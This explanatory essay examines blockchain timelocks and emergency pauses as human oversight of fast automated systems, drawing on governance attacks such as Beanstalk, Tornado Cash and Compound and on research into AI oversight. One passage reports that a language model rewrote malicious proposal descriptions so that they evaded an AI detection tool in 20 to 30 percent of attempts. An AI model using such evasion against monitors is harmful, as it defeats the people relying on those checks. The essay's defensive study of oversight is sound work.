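# Mandatory delays and emergency pauses as human oversight of fast automated systems

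## What are timelocks and emergency pauses, and what would make them real oversight?

Timelocks and emergency pauses let people interrupt software that otherwise runs on its own. Both are common on blockchains, public ledgers that many independent computers keep in agreement without a central operator. Programs on these ledgers hold money and can lend or exchange it in seconds without human approval. A timelock keeps an approved change to such a program publicly visible for a fixed time, often two days, before it can take effect. An emergency pause immediately switches off some or all of the program's functions.

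Thieves have been testing timelocks and emergency pauses in decentralized protocols for ten years. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) examined 705 incidents and estimated that emergency mechanisms could have addressed about $10 billion of losses between 2016 and 2026. Few other automated systems have such a long public record of people trying to intervene in time, which makes it useful to anyone who wants humans to oversee fast software, including AI agents.

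### How a smart contract acts, and who can change it

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and runs automatically when called. Despite the name, it involves no signatures or court enforcement. A lending contract, for example, holds deposits and pays out a loan to any caller who has posted enough collateral. The code checks only the conditions its programmers wrote. If they made a mistake and a caller finds an input that meets those conditions and withdraws everything the contract holds, the program will still carry out the withdrawal. A protocol is a set of smart contracts that together offer one service, such as lending or exchange.

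Calls arrive as transactions. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. A user signs the transaction with a private key. One of the network's computers checks its form, holds it in a pool with other waiting transactions, and passes it on. Validators then gather valid transactions into a block and add the block to the chain. On Ethereum, the blockchain where most of the events in this record took place, a new block arrives about every twelve seconds, so a call normally takes effect within seconds.

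Strict finality, the point at which rational validators would no longer reorganise a block, comes somewhat later. A victim can't use the gap to recover the money, though, because no bank can recall the payment and no operator can void the block. Reversing the payment requires persuading the people who run the network to adopt altered software. Ethereum's community adopted such software in 2016, after a thief took about $50 million from a collective fund called The DAO. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on such organisations, notes that the decision was controversial and that the original, unaltered chain still runs under another name.

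Programmers still want to be able to fix their mistakes, so they usually use a proxy. Users call one contract at a fixed address, and it passes every call to a second contract that holds the logic. Anyone who can point the proxy at a different contract can rewrite every rule of the protocol, including who owns what. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) lists malicious upgrades among the risks of the pattern for this reason.

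Sometimes a single keyholder has this power, so one stolen key is enough to take everything. *Lessons Not Learned* (2026), which sets out a scoring scheme for bridges (services that carry assets between blockchains), treats an upgrade path with a single-key owner as having no delay. It also covers how many independent parties an upgrade needs. A multisig, an account that acts only when a set number of its keyholders sign (for example, 2 of 5), is sturdier because a thief needs several keys. The honest holders also need to find one another and agree before the account can act.

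The third arrangement is a governance vote, in which holders of the protocol's tokens make the decision, usually with votes weighted by the number of tokens held. Tokens trade freely, like company shares, and many holders delegate their votes to someone who follows the proposals more closely. Before voting opens, the contract takes a snapshot of everyone's balance and counts only those tokens. This guards against flash loans, which let someone borrow huge sums and repay them within a single transaction. Beanstalk, a stablecoin protocol, lacked this protection in April 2022. Feichtinger and colleagues recount how an attacker borrowed about $1 billion, briefly held a two-thirds majority, and used an emergency function to carry out a malicious proposal immediately. The attack caused roughly $182 million in damage.

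### The timelock, step by step

Banks were the first to use timelocks. By the 1870s some American vault doors had clocks that kept them shut until a set hour, even if someone dialled the right combination. On 29 May 1875 robbers in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, took a banker's family hostage to make him open the vault. His bank had fitted a time lock only days before. The lock had taken away even an honest officer's power to open the vault, so he could not obey the robbers, and they left without harming anyone.

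A blockchain timelock does the same to a protocol's administrators, and it also makes pending changes public, since anyone can read the queue. Compound, a lending protocol on Ethereum, added one in a 2019 upgrade. OpenZeppelin (2019), the security firm that audited the upgrade, described it as a move from "instant, forced" changes to "time-delayed, opt-out" ones. The timelock became the administrator of Compound's other contracts, so administrative changes had to wait in the queue before reaching them. The pseudonymous engineer cursedid0l points out in *compound v2 proposal execution and timelock* that another benefit was that Compound could later replace its voting contract and keep the timelock.

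The documentation that Compound publishes for this system sets out the full path of a change:

1. Someone who commands at least 25,000 votes submits a proposal. It consists of up to ten exact instructions to the protocol's contracts, plus a description in ordinary language.
2. Two days of review follow. The contract then records voting weights, and voting runs for three days. The proposal passes with a majority and at least 400,000 votes in favour.
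3. Anyone may now queue it in the timelock, which starts the clock.
4. The proposal waits two days. This is the delay window, the time between the queuing of a change and the first moment anyone can execute it. The author can cancel throughout, and so can any other person if the author's voting weight has dropped below the 25,000 threshold.
5. After the two days anyone may execute the proposal, and its instructions run exactly as written. If nobody does so within a further fourteen days, by cursedid0l's account, it expires.

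The whole process takes at least a week. The review stage was added in 2021. Before then, voting opened one block after a proposal appeared, within seconds. Compound (2021) proposed the change, citing a recurring request for time to audit new contracts for errors before voting on them.

Compound also has a veto holder, a person or body that can cancel a queued change or stop the system. Its community multisig can cancel any proposal it judges malicious or technically unsound. That power was due to expire in September 2026, but Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026) extends it to February 2030, and the protocol has since executed the proposal.

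Many protocols build their timelocks from ready-made parts, and OpenZeppelin publishes a widely used set. Its standard timelock separates four roles: proposers schedule operations, cancellers withdraw them, executors carry them out once the timer has expired, and an administrator assigns the other three roles. A proposal to shorten the delay must itself go through the timelock and wait out the old delay. According to the OpenZeppelin reference documentation, accounts that receive the power to propose at set-up also receive the power to cancel, so unless a protocol appoints a separate canceller, only the party proposing a change can veto it. The set-up also allows for an outside administrator who can bypass the timelock when assigning roles, and the documentation advises that this account give up its power once the system is running. The scoring scheme in *Lessons Not Learned* checks for weaknesses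 like these, including a guardian who can execute early and an administrator who is also a proposer.

Delays range from nothing to several weeks. Compound's timelock can be set to anywhere from two to thirty days. *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (2023) examined ten token-governed organisations and found a timelock in only three, including a seven-day one at MolochDAO. The organisations that relied on a multisig had none, though a protocol can use both. Delays were even less common among layer-2 networks, which process transactions away from Ethereum and post the results back to it. In a snapshot of 129 such projects, Ishmaev and colleagues found that about 86 percent allowed instant upgrades with no exit window.

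An exit window is the time users have to withdraw before a change they dislike takes effect, and it can be much shorter than the delay. Optimistic rollups, a family of layer-2 networks, hold withdrawals for about a week so that others can challenge false claims. A two-day delay on such a network gives veto holders two days to act, but it is too short for ordinary users to leave by the official route. *An Architecture for Decentralised Deployment and Operation of Blockchain Applications* (2026) distinguishes the waits in a governance system by purpose. The waits before and during a vote serve the voters, and only the timelock delay exists so that "all users can react and prepare accordingly".

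### The pause, step by step

An emergency pause is simpler than a timelock. The contract stores a switch, and each function the programmers chose to guard checks it before doing anything else. When the switch is on, the function rejects every call. An authorised account flips the switch with one ordinary transaction, which takes effect in the next block or so. Containment time is the time from detection of an attack to the moment a pause, freeze or halt takes effect. Because the transaction is so quick, most of that time is spent working out what is happening and collecting signatures.

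Compound's version shows how precisely a designer can limit this power. The 2019 upgrade created a "pause guardian" that can act outside the timelock to instantly stop new deposits, new loans, transfers of deposit tokens, and liquidations, in which the protocol lets outsiders seize and sell the collateral behind a bad loan. The guardian cannot stop people from withdrawing their deposits or repaying their loans. In the first draft the guardian could also lift a pause. Compound removed that ability during the audit, so only the protocol's administrator, the timelock, can switch functions back on, which takes the ordinary week of review, vote and delay.

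The community multisig that can cancel proposals also holds the guardian role. According to an incident-response guide by OpenZeppelin, its members include people from the community, outside security firms (including OpenZeppelin) and the company that first built the protocol, and they work under written policies on when to act.

A guardian can abuse even this narrow power. The 2019 auditors observed that a guardian with a large loan could gamble with the borrowed money and pause liquidations if the market turned against them, keeping any gains while other users bore the losses. They also found that a hostile guardian could have blocked their own replacement by naming a different successor before the new guardian accepted the role. Compound fixed the second problem by letting the administrator replace the guardian in a single step. The first had no clean fix, because removing the power to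 pause liquidations would leave the protocol exposed to one class of bugs.

Elem and Talmon sort emergency stops by scope, from a whole network down through a single asset, a protocol and one feature of a protocol to an individual account. The broadest is a chain halt, which stops a whole blockchain and so affects all its users. BNB Chain halted in October 2022 during a $570 million theft. A freeze blocks particular assets or accounts while the rest of the system keeps running, as when the company behind the dollar token USDT blacklists an address. Elem and Talmon also sort stops by who can trigger them: a fixed set of keyholders, a delegated body such as a security council (a small appointed or elected multisig with emergency powers), or a full vote. A few keyholders can act quickly, but users have to trust their discretion. A full vote has more legitimacy but may well finish too late to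 stop a theft.

Every pause also blocks users who did nothing wrong. OpenZeppelin's guide describes a pause as a denial of service for all other users, which trades availability for integrity until someone can install a repair.

### What each device can and cannot stop

A timelock delays only the changes that pass through it. Suppose a lending contract contains a faulty line that lets a borrower withdraw collateral twice. Even a thirty-day timelock wouldn't slow a thief who finds it, because he doesn't need to propose a change, win a vote or wait in a queue. He calls the function as any borrower would, and the next block includes his transaction.

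So delays are a check on administrators and voters, while pauses are for stopping attackers. Delays also apply to attackers who have stolen an administrator's keys or bought or borrowed votes, because they have to go through the same queue. The auditors of the 2019 Compound upgrade noted that the two days that would warn users about a rogue administrator would also prevent an honest one from shutting down a function after somebody found a critical bug. They gave this as their reason for the pause guardian, and for keeping it outside the timelock.

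Timelocks and pauses also differ in who controls the timing. The protocol's designers choose the length of a delay, which begins with a public event that anyone can watch for. A pause responds to an attack, and the attacker decides when that starts and how fast it goes. OpenZeppelin's guide notes that attacks often last seconds or minutes and that a single transaction can carry off millions, and a pause is too late once the theft is complete. But the guide also says that several of the largest thefts in the year it was written took many transactions, and that a rapid response after the first could have saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

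A few designs delay ordinary transactions as well. Matter Labs, the company behind one layer-2 network, delayed the final settlement of its blocks on Ethereum for a set period so that its staff could reverse a batch containing an attack. Some bridges limit how much money can leave in a given time, so a thief has to make several withdrawals. These measures slow attackers who exploit faulty code, but also every honest user. Matter Labs planned to drop its waiting period eventually.

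### Five conditions for oversight

Giving someone a veto often fails to produce effective human oversight. Research on why this happens when people supervise AI provides a test that fits blockchains well: overseers need notice of an action, an understanding of it, enough time to respond, the power to stop it, and independence from whoever wants it.

Most of this comes from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and asks what a person must have to do that reliably. The person needs causal power over the system or its effects, "epistemic access" (enough knowledge of the situation and of what would help), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. If any of these is missing, the person cannot reliably reduce risk. For example, an overseer without causal power can only watch the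 harm happen, and one with the wrong intentions may contribute to it.

The requirement that an overseer have the power to intervene applies directly to blockchains. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The blockchain equivalent is a canceller role on a timelock that the administrator can bypass.

Epistemic access here has two parts, noticing a queued change and understanding it, which can fail separately. Every queued change is public immediately, but it may go unnoticed if no one is watching the queue, and a person who notices a page of machine instructions may still not know what they do. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Keeping an Eye on AI* between whether the relevant signs are available, whether the overseer detects them, and whether the overseer interprets them correctly.

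Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as something that erodes the other conditions, because a person with only a few seconds to respond cannot understand a warning, and someone with even less time cannot press the button. Since a timelock provides little besides time, time should be its own condition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also lists time to assess the evidence as a separate need, alongside usable evidence, authority to intervene and a means of changing the outcome. It argues that approval from a reviewer who lacks these is largely a formality.

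Independence covers the remaining conditions. Fitting intentions tend to fail when a person's roles conflict. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must also police the fairness of the hiring software, and a pause guardian with a large loan has the same kind of conflict. Independence also covers the part of self-control that concerns freedom of action, since a keyholder threatened with a gun is not independent of the person threatening them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) calls for something slightly different and also valuable, an independent basis for judgment, which a veto holder lacks if they read only the proposer's own summary.

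Any such list faces a serious objection. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. Judges often override the risk scores they are given, typically for the worse. London police judged three times as many of a face-recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. Seven of the policies demanded "meaningful" oversight, in which people have the authority to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and do not rely unduly on its advice. Green argues that these requirements either fail to improve decisions or are extremely hard to meet. Having a human in the loop also creates a false sense of security, and that person takes the blame when things go wrong.

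Some of Green's evidence transfers poorly to timelocks because it concerns people who judge a stream of predictions one case at a time, whereas a veto holder on a timelock sees occasional, discrete changes before they take effect. The veto holder's position is closer to the remedy Green proposes, in which an agency must justify an algorithm in writing and win public approval before using it. Green's central demand, that nobody should rely on human oversight without evidence that it works, still applies. Gaube and colleagues likewise define oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The five conditions are best read as necessary, and only the record of attacks can show how often meeting them was enough.

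Notice, time and power may not be enough for oversight, as an accident near Boston in February 2026 shows. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell at the foot of a station escalator, where his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders walked past him for more than twenty minutes. A marked stop button was within reach and anybody was allowed to press it, but nobody did until a transit employee came. The man died ten days later. The riders had notice, time and power, and they had no stake in keeping the escalator running. Perez argues that a stop is an institution that has to settle who may act and on what evidence, and that the button is only one part of it. Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that oversight must be deliberately assigned to particular people. For a protocol, this means a veto that any of thousands of token holders might organise is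 worth less than it looks unless it is somebody's job to watch.

### The time condition

For a timelock, the requirement of enough time becomes a piece of arithmetic. Veto holders can stop a harmful change only if

delay > time to notice + time to understand + time to agree + time to act

Suppose a timelock delays a change by 48 hours, and someone notices the queued change at hour 20. Engineers need 12 hours to work out what the code would do. The multisig's members, spread over several time zones, need 10 hours to reach one another, argue and sign, and sending the cancellation takes another hour. The response takes 23 hours in total, so the veto lands at hour 43, five hours before the change could take effect. If someone first notices the change at hour 30, the same response ends at hour 53, five hours too late. To stop the change in this example, someone has to notice it before hour 25.

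A hostile proposer can manipulate every term, for instance by queuing on a holiday or burying the harmful instruction among nine useful ones. Compound's fourteen-day execution window doesn't guarantee more time to respond, because veto holders can cancel only until execution, and a thief will execute in the first block that permits it. Starting to read earlier does help. A proposal that has to go through Compound's review and vote is public for at least seven days before it can run, so a reader who begins on the first day has more than three times the 48 hours available when a multisig can queue changes directly.

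Users who just want to leave need less time because they don't have to agree with anyone. They only have to notice the pending change, understand it and withdraw, provided the protocol can pay them out in time.

Unlike a timelock's delay, the time available for an emergency pause depends on how long the attacker needs to finish. People must detect the attack and contain it within that time to stop it from succeeding in full. If the whole theft fits into one transaction, they have at most the few seconds between its broadcast and the next block, and not even those if the thief sends it privately to a validator. A theft that takes an hour gives people time to intervene, and a pause then saves whatever the thief has not yet reached.

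## Do delays let people catch harmful changes in time?

Attacks through governance votes have succeeded at least as often as they have failed, even though most votes last for days and anyone can watch them. *Understanding Security Issues in the DAO Governance Process* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues) lists thirteen such attacks from 2021 to 2023, ten of them as successful. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines ten attacks in which somebody acquired enough voting tokens to push a proposal through, and five of those succeeded. The lists overlap, and they disagree about Venus, a lending protocol attacked in September 2021. The first paper counts that attack as a success, while the second reports that a veto holder cancelled the proposal after it had won a majority.

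Speed explains only some of the successes. In many of the cases below, the defenders had days to respond, and the outcome depended on whether someone read the proposal, understood what it would do and could cancel it.

### How often a proposal is harmful

Anyone who watches a queue of proposals will spend nearly all their time on harmless ones. *Mind the Gap* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to a base rate. It compared the written descriptions of 10,190 executed proposals, from 358 token-governed organisations on Ethereum, with what the code did. It classified 69 of them as clearly malicious, or about one in 150, and most of these involved small treasuries or did limited damage. The share of attempts must be somewhat higher, because the count leaves out malicious proposals that never ran and those whose descriptions matched their code, such as a power grab that its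 author described honestly.

The same search found 475 proposals with misleading or missing descriptions but no sign of bad intent. A reader who treats a mismatch as a warning will therefore get about seven false alarms for each attempted theft. Ma and colleagues applied a stricter test to 35,518 proposals across several blockchains and found that only 3,018 had descriptions covering everything their code would do. A proposal failed if its description left out a single address or amount, so the result reflects carelessness far more than bad intent.

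Ma and colleagues report that their method detects all thirteen of the attacks they collected. It flagged twelve of them because their descriptions were missing or incomplete, but so were the descriptions of about 91 percent of the proposals they examined. This weakens their claim, because a warning that applies to so many proposals doesn't help a veto holder decide which ones to block.

Some attackers made very little effort to disguise their malicious proposals. At a project called Aggregated Finance, voters passed a proposal to transfer 90 ether, Ethereum's currency, even though its entire description was the letter "a". A more careful attacker targeted Fei, a stablecoin protocol, with a proposal that described a routine trade of tokens for about $94,000, copied from one that voters had approved before. Its code would have given the attacker control over the protocol's upgrades.

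Few people are in a position to catch a harmful change. Feichtinger and colleagues measured turnout at 26 organisations and found that, on average, token holders used only 5 percent of all tokens in a vote. Cai and colleagues assume that voters rely on a proposal's description and rarely decode its instructions. They did not test this, but *How to Hack a DAO*, by the security auditor Neodyme, similarly describes voters who skim the text or copy what others have done.

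The timelock after a vote gives people little time to catch a harmful proposal they missed earlier. Pahari and colleagues examined 48 large organisations, half of which vote on the blockchain. Nine of those let proposals run as soon as they passed, and the rest delayed them by one to three days.

### Attacks that people caught

Compound had weeks of warning before the vote that nearly cost it $24 million. On 6 May 2024 a group called the Golden Boys, led by a large token holder known as Humpy, proposed putting 92,000 of Compound's COMP tokens into an investment vault called goldCOMP. The group submitted the proposal for a vote before raising it on the forum, according to *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War* by alextnetto.eth, guiriba.eth and colleagues. Members objected that they would lose control of the money. Protos' *Compound DAO asleep at the wheel as $25M governance ‘attack’ passes*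 reports that votes against outnumbered votes in favour by more than seven to one before the proposal was withdrawn. A second attempt in July also failed.

By then Michael Lewellen, who worked at OpenZeppelin and advised Compound on security, had connected several accounts buying COMP to the goldCOMP proposals. He published a warning, and The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) names four groups active in Compound's governance that backed him. Five wallets had delegated more than 228,000 COMP to the proposals' author. The Defiant calculated that this and the author's own tokens came to over 81 percent of the 400,000 votes a proposal needed.

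Proposal 289 appeared on 24 July and asked for 499,000 COMP, more than five times the original request. Voting opened late on a Thursday and ran through the weekend, and Lewellen suspected the timing was deliberate. Pahari and colleagues reconstructed the count from the blockchain and found that, with 34 minutes left, the proposal had about 118,600 votes, less than a third of what it needed. Another 563,591 votes then came in, the last of them eight minutes before the close, and the proposal passed by fewer than 50,000. Forum members had expected the group to control around 325,000 votes, but it had more than twice that, including about 118,000 tokens borrowed from Compound.

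The defenders knew who was behind the proposal and what it would do, but they misjudged the number of votes against them, and the late voting left them no time to find more of their own. Compound's timelock then gave them two days to respond, but nobody held a veto over the protocol's proposals, so they could only bargain. The Golden Boys agreed to withdraw the proposal, and its page on the voting site Tally, *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024), now shows it as cancelled. Compound's voters later created the veto that the community multisig holds today.

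Changing the voting rules might have been enough. Pahari and colleagues found three organisations that extend a vote by two days if it reaches the required turnout late, and a fourth, Lido, that accepts only opposing votes on the last day. Either rule would have given Compound's other voters a chance to respond. Almost none of the other organisations they studied had such a rule.

A veto at Compound would also have been hard to justify as a guard against fraud, because the Golden Boys said what they wanted and won the vote under the rules. Pahari and colleagues still think a veto would have been justified, given the last-minute voting and the strong opposition on the forum. But it would have meant a few keyholders overruling a majority of the votes cast, as the veto holder did at Venus.

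Yam Finance stopped an attack on its treasury of about $3.1 million in July 2022 because someone noticed the harmful proposal in time and there was already a working way to cancel it. The attacker had reused the description of an earlier proposal, which promised to return rewards to the organisation, but Ma and colleagues show that the code would have transferred ownership of the governance contract. The Block's *Yam Finance thwarts governance attack aimed at hijacking its treasury* (2022) reports that the attack began on 7 July and was detected two days later. Coinspeaker's *Yam Finance Foils Governance Attack Seeking to Control $3 Million Treasury* dates the first suspicious transactions to 9 July, which would mean that the team noticed within hours. In both accounts, the proposal already had enough votes to be valid when the team had it cancelled.

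Indexed Finance survived mostly by luck. It ran cryptocurrency index funds until a hack in 2021, after which its developers left and its voting token fell to a fraction of a cent. Its treasury still held around $92,000. A proposal needed 400,000 votes, according to the crypto exchange Binance's summary of Blockworks' reporting (2023), so someone could buy enough tokens for less than $4,000.

On 16 November 2023 an attacker spent ten hours buying tokens and then submitted an untitled proposal with a two-day voting period. No member of the organisation was watching. According to Blockworks' *Blackmail thwarts $90K ‘hostile governance attack’ on DAO*, a stranger spotted the proposal and tried to blackmail the attacker. When that failed, the stranger alerted Laurence Day, a former contributor with 30,000 followers on social media. Day asked his followers to vote, and the proposal narrowly lost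 a few hours later. Feichtinger and colleagues point out an easier way to stop the proposal, which nobody used. The attacker had sold the tokens before the vote ended and fallen below the threshold for proposers, so anybody could have cancelled the proposal.

On 21 November, the community proposed locking the treasury away permanently. A second attacker arrived the next day and bought too many tokens for the community to outvote. Those tokens didn't count on the community's proposal because voting had already begun, and that proposal would take effect before any the attacker could pass. This gave the founders leverage. One of them, Dillon Kellar, offered the attacker $10,000 and threatened to destroy the treasury if the attacker refused. The Block's *Indexed DAO to distribute remaining treasury after defeating hijack attempts* reports that the attacker asked for $17,000, then accepted the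 original offer with four hours left.

Pahari and colleagues credit the five failures in their set to trusted parties who could veto a proposal or refuse to carry it out. Indexed Finance does not fit that explanation, because voters stopped the first attack there, a payment ended the second, and the organisation handed control to a multisig only afterwards. The waiting period helped in both attacks, giving a stranger's tip time to spread in the first and the two sides time to negotiate in the second.

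### Attacks that passed in plain sight

Members of Synthetify, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, had seven days to vote against the proposal that emptied their treasury, but none of them voted. The exchange had been inactive since December 2022. Feichtinger and colleagues describe how an attacker bought more voting tokens than the three largest holders had, then submitted more than twenty meaningless proposals over two months to see if anyone would respond, and nobody did. In October 2023 the attacker submitted one that looked like the rest but contained code to withdraw the funds. About $230,000 had gone by the time members noticed, according to Blockworks' *DAO on Solana loses $230K after ‘attack proposal’ goes unnoticed*.

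Every condition could have been met except the first, that someone notice the proposal. Anyone who opened the last proposal would have had days to work out what it did, and the other holders might have voted it down. Ma and colleagues blame a lack of documentation on how members could take part, but that seems a minor factor in an organisation that had been idle for most of a year. Solana's co-founder Anatoly Yakovenko argued after the theft that organisations like this one need a council with a veto. When Blockworks (2023) asked how a council would have helped, given that nobody had noticed the proposal, he replied that the council should be paid to keep watch.

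Yuan Finance had a veto holder in September 2021 but still lost about $250,000. Pahari and colleagues report only that the veto holder did not cancel the malicious proposal. Attackers can also interfere with notifications. In the February 2022 takeover of Build Finance, which cost about $470,000, the attacker disabled chat server features that would have alerted more members to the vote, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *BuildFinance DAO project treasury drained after "hostile takeover"*.

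Two recent cases suggest that catching a harmful change depends heavily on someone checking the proposals. On 6 July 2026 an attacker spent roughly $4 million on voting tokens and used them to take about $20.5 million from Bonk DAO, another organisation on Solana. Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) says that some months earlier, voters at the Reserve protocol had rejected a nearly identical proposal within 24 hours. Hypernative sells monitoring software and has Reserve as a customer, so it has a reason to credit detection. Differences in who held the tokens might also partly explain why the outcomes differed.

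Voters at Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' cryptocurrency together to hide where it came from, looked at a harmful proposal and still approved it. In May 2023 an attacker bought voting tokens and submitted a proposal that, according to its description, used the same logic as one the community had already approved. The new proposal had one added instruction, which allowed the contract to delete itself.

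The addition mattered because a proposal there only pointed to a contract's address, so voters approved whatever code would be at that address when the proposal ran. Ma and colleagues report that after the vote, but before execution, the attacker triggered the deletion. The attacker then put malicious code at the same address, using a method of creating contracts that allows a new one to replace a deleted one. The old vote still applied, so the governance system ran the new code. OpenZeppelin (2023) estimated that $275 million was at risk and about $750,000 was stolen.

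A careful voter could have read every line of the original contract and still missed the danger. To spot it, they would have needed to know why a contract with an ordinary purpose might include code to delete itself, and what could replace it. The time between approval and execution gave the attacker a chance to replace the contract, so anyone who had already reviewed the original was relying on code that had been deleted.

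Software can help people catch some harmful proposals. Cai and colleagues built a tool that copies the state of the blockchain just after somebody submits a proposal, runs the proposal on the copy and records its actions. A language model then searches the proposal's description for words that justify each action. On 3,864 proposals that experts had labelled, the tool caught 98 percent of the mismatches between descriptions and actions, and about one in five of its warnings was false. When the researchers had another model rewrite malicious descriptions to get past the tool, roughly 20 to 30 percent of the attempts succeeded, depending on how much the attacker knew about the tool.

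A test run at submission would not have exposed the Tornado Cash attack, because the code was still harmless at that point. Somebody would have had to repeat the test just before execution or notice that the contract could be replaced. Ma and colleagues checked separately for replaceable contracts. They found 110 contracts called by proposals in their collection that were created by the method that makes replacement possible, but none could delete itself, which replacement also requires.

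### Attacks that went round the delay

In the flash-loan attack on Beanstalk, described earlier, the proposal gained its majority and took effect within one transaction, which left no time to object. Until then it had no majority, and its text said it would donate money to Ukraine. Beanstalk's designers had built the emergency function for occasions when waiting would be dangerous, but its two-thirds requirement did not protect against borrowed votes.

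A compulsory delay alone would have offered limited protection. Neodyme describes how a determined attacker could get around it. If the system releases the voting tokens when the vote ends, the attacker can repay the loan immediately, cover the fees themselves, and wait. When the delay ends, they execute the approved proposal, which is still in the queue, and recover their costs from the treasury. The delay protects the treasury only if someone can cancel the proposal before then. Neodyme suggests giving that power to a council or a second vote, and adds that it is better still to prevent anyone from voting and withdrawing tokens in the same transaction.

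In July 2022, an attacker removed the delay at Audius, a music-streaming protocol. A bug let the attacker run the set-up routine of its governance contract again and change the settings without a proposal. The attacker also shortened the voting period and assigned themselves an enormous number of votes, then passed a proposal to send themselves the protocol's tokens. Ma and colleagues put the loss at $1.1 million.

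A year earlier, in August 2021, OpenZeppelin disclosed a similar weakness in its standard timelock, whose roles the previous section described. The contract carried out a batch of instructions before checking that the batch had waited long enough. An account with permission to execute could therefore submit a batch that set the delay to zero, gave the account permission to propose and scheduled the batch itself. The check then passed because the batch was now scheduled with no delay. Some protocols let anyone execute batches, as Compound does with its own timelock, and anyone could have taken control of the timelock in those that used the flawed version. OpenZeppelin released a corrected version the same month.

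Meeting the human parts of the oversight test would not have helped with Audius or this flaw. Even an attentive, independent veto holder who understood the code well would have had nothing to cancel, because the harmful change never waited in the queue.

### What the counts leave out

A defender of delays can object that these tallies make delays look worse than they are because they count only known attacks. Successful thefts make the news, but proposals withdrawn after a warning usually don't, and an attacker who gives up on seeing a two-day wait and a veto holder leaves no evidence.

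There is some evidence that delays have let people catch mistakes without attracting much notice. In 2024 reviewers from OpenZeppelin found a mistake in a Compound proposal to send tokens to Optimism, a layer-2 network. The proposal gave the COMP token's address on a different network, so the transfer would have gone through without an error but left $120,000 permanently out of reach. The reviewers told the sponsor, who cancelled the proposal. Pahari and colleagues also count nine proposals at Aave, a large lending protocol, that were cancelled after winning their votes. They do not say how many were harmful, and they note that organisations sometimes cancel proposals because market conditions have changed. Still, both examples suggest that waiting periods catch ordinary mistakes that a list of attacks would leave out.

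There is much less evidence for deterrence. Pahari and colleagues believe that a veto holder would have discouraged the Golden Boys from proposing the transfer. This is a guess about one group, though a plausible one, since the group spent millions of dollars on tokens and a veto could have made the purchase useless.

Unreported cases also include successful thefts. Nine of the 69 malicious proposals that Cai and colleagues found were unknown until the researchers reported them and the projects confirmed them, and most of the 69 involved small organisations whose losses few people would hear about. Nobody has measured whether unreported rescues outnumber unreported thefts. The possibility of unreported rescues is a good reason not to treat ten successful attacks out of thirteen as the failure rate of delays, but it doesn't provide a better figure.

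Deterrence also depends on attackers believing that somebody will look, and they can test this cheaply. The Synthetify attacker did so for two months, with proposals that would have aroused little suspicion if anyone had asked about them. Rejecting the first one would have shown that the organisation's members were reading the proposals. After twenty had passed without a vote from anyone else, the attacker knew that the seven-day wait carried almost no risk.

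## When does the delay itself cause the loss?

A timelock delays a repair for as long as it delays an attack. If voters approve a change that contains a mistake, money can keep leaving until the delay ends and the correction takes effect. This happened to Compound twice in a year, both times because of a faulty upgrade.

### Compound's errors of 2021 and 2022

Compound rewards its users with COMP, its voting token. Until September 2021, it split the rewards in each market equally between lenders and borrowers. Proposal 62 let voters set separate rates for lenders and borrowers, and also fixed a small bug. Several community members had vetted it, according to the Tally Newsletter, a publication about token voting. The proposal passed by 729,781 votes to none and took effect on 29 September.

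The new code contained an error that let some users claim far more COMP than they had earned. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) reports that users had taken about 168,000 COMP, worth around $50 million, by that evening, and that another 112,000 remained in the contract. Robert Leshner, the founder of the company that built Compound, said that there were "no admin controls or community tools" to stop the distribution and that any change would take seven days. The pause guardian could not pause rewards. Compound's first voting contract also had a guardian who could bypass the normal process, as OpenZeppelin (2020) noted when auditing it, but Leshner's statement implies that this power no longer existed by 2021.

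Leshner put the worst case at 280,000 COMP, the amount in the faulty contract when the upgrade took effect. That estimate was too low, because a second contract, the Reservoir, supplied the faulty one with more. The Reservoir gained half a COMP with every new block, and any user could call a function that sent its accumulated tokens to the faulty contract. Nobody had called the function for about two months, so the Reservoir held more than 200,000 COMP. *Compound*, an article on Rekt, a site that chronicles cryptocurrency losses, describes a team that could only wait and hope nobody would notice. Three and a half days after the error took effect, someone called the function and sent another $68.8 million to the faulty contract.

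Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) gives the final count. Users returned 163,000 of the COMP they had wrongly claimed and still held about 200,000, so wrongful claims totaled about 363,000. Another 130,000 stayed in the contract unclaimed. Users took 168,000 on the first evening and roughly 195,000 more, worth almost $60 million at that evening's price, while the repair was waiting. The timelock took only two of the seven days, and review and voting took the rest.

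Within hours of the discovery, a contributor called Arr00 submitted Proposal 63, which would have temporarily switched off the rewards. Even a proposal to stop the rewards had to go through the same seven-day process as any other change. Other companies' software claimed COMP automatically whenever their customers made a transaction, and switching off the rewards would have made those transactions fail. Some voters thought uninterrupted service mattered more than the COMP still at risk. The proposal won by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221, but Arr00 cancelled it on 6 October because of the damage it would do to those services. Proposal 64, which corrected the error and kept most rewards running, took effect two days later.

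According to Blockworks, Leshner thought the error should prompt protocols to improve how they introduce changes. Compound tried to do this by hiring OpenZeppelin in December 2021. Webber (2022), writing for the firm, counts twelve audits over the following year, but a second faulty upgrade still got through.

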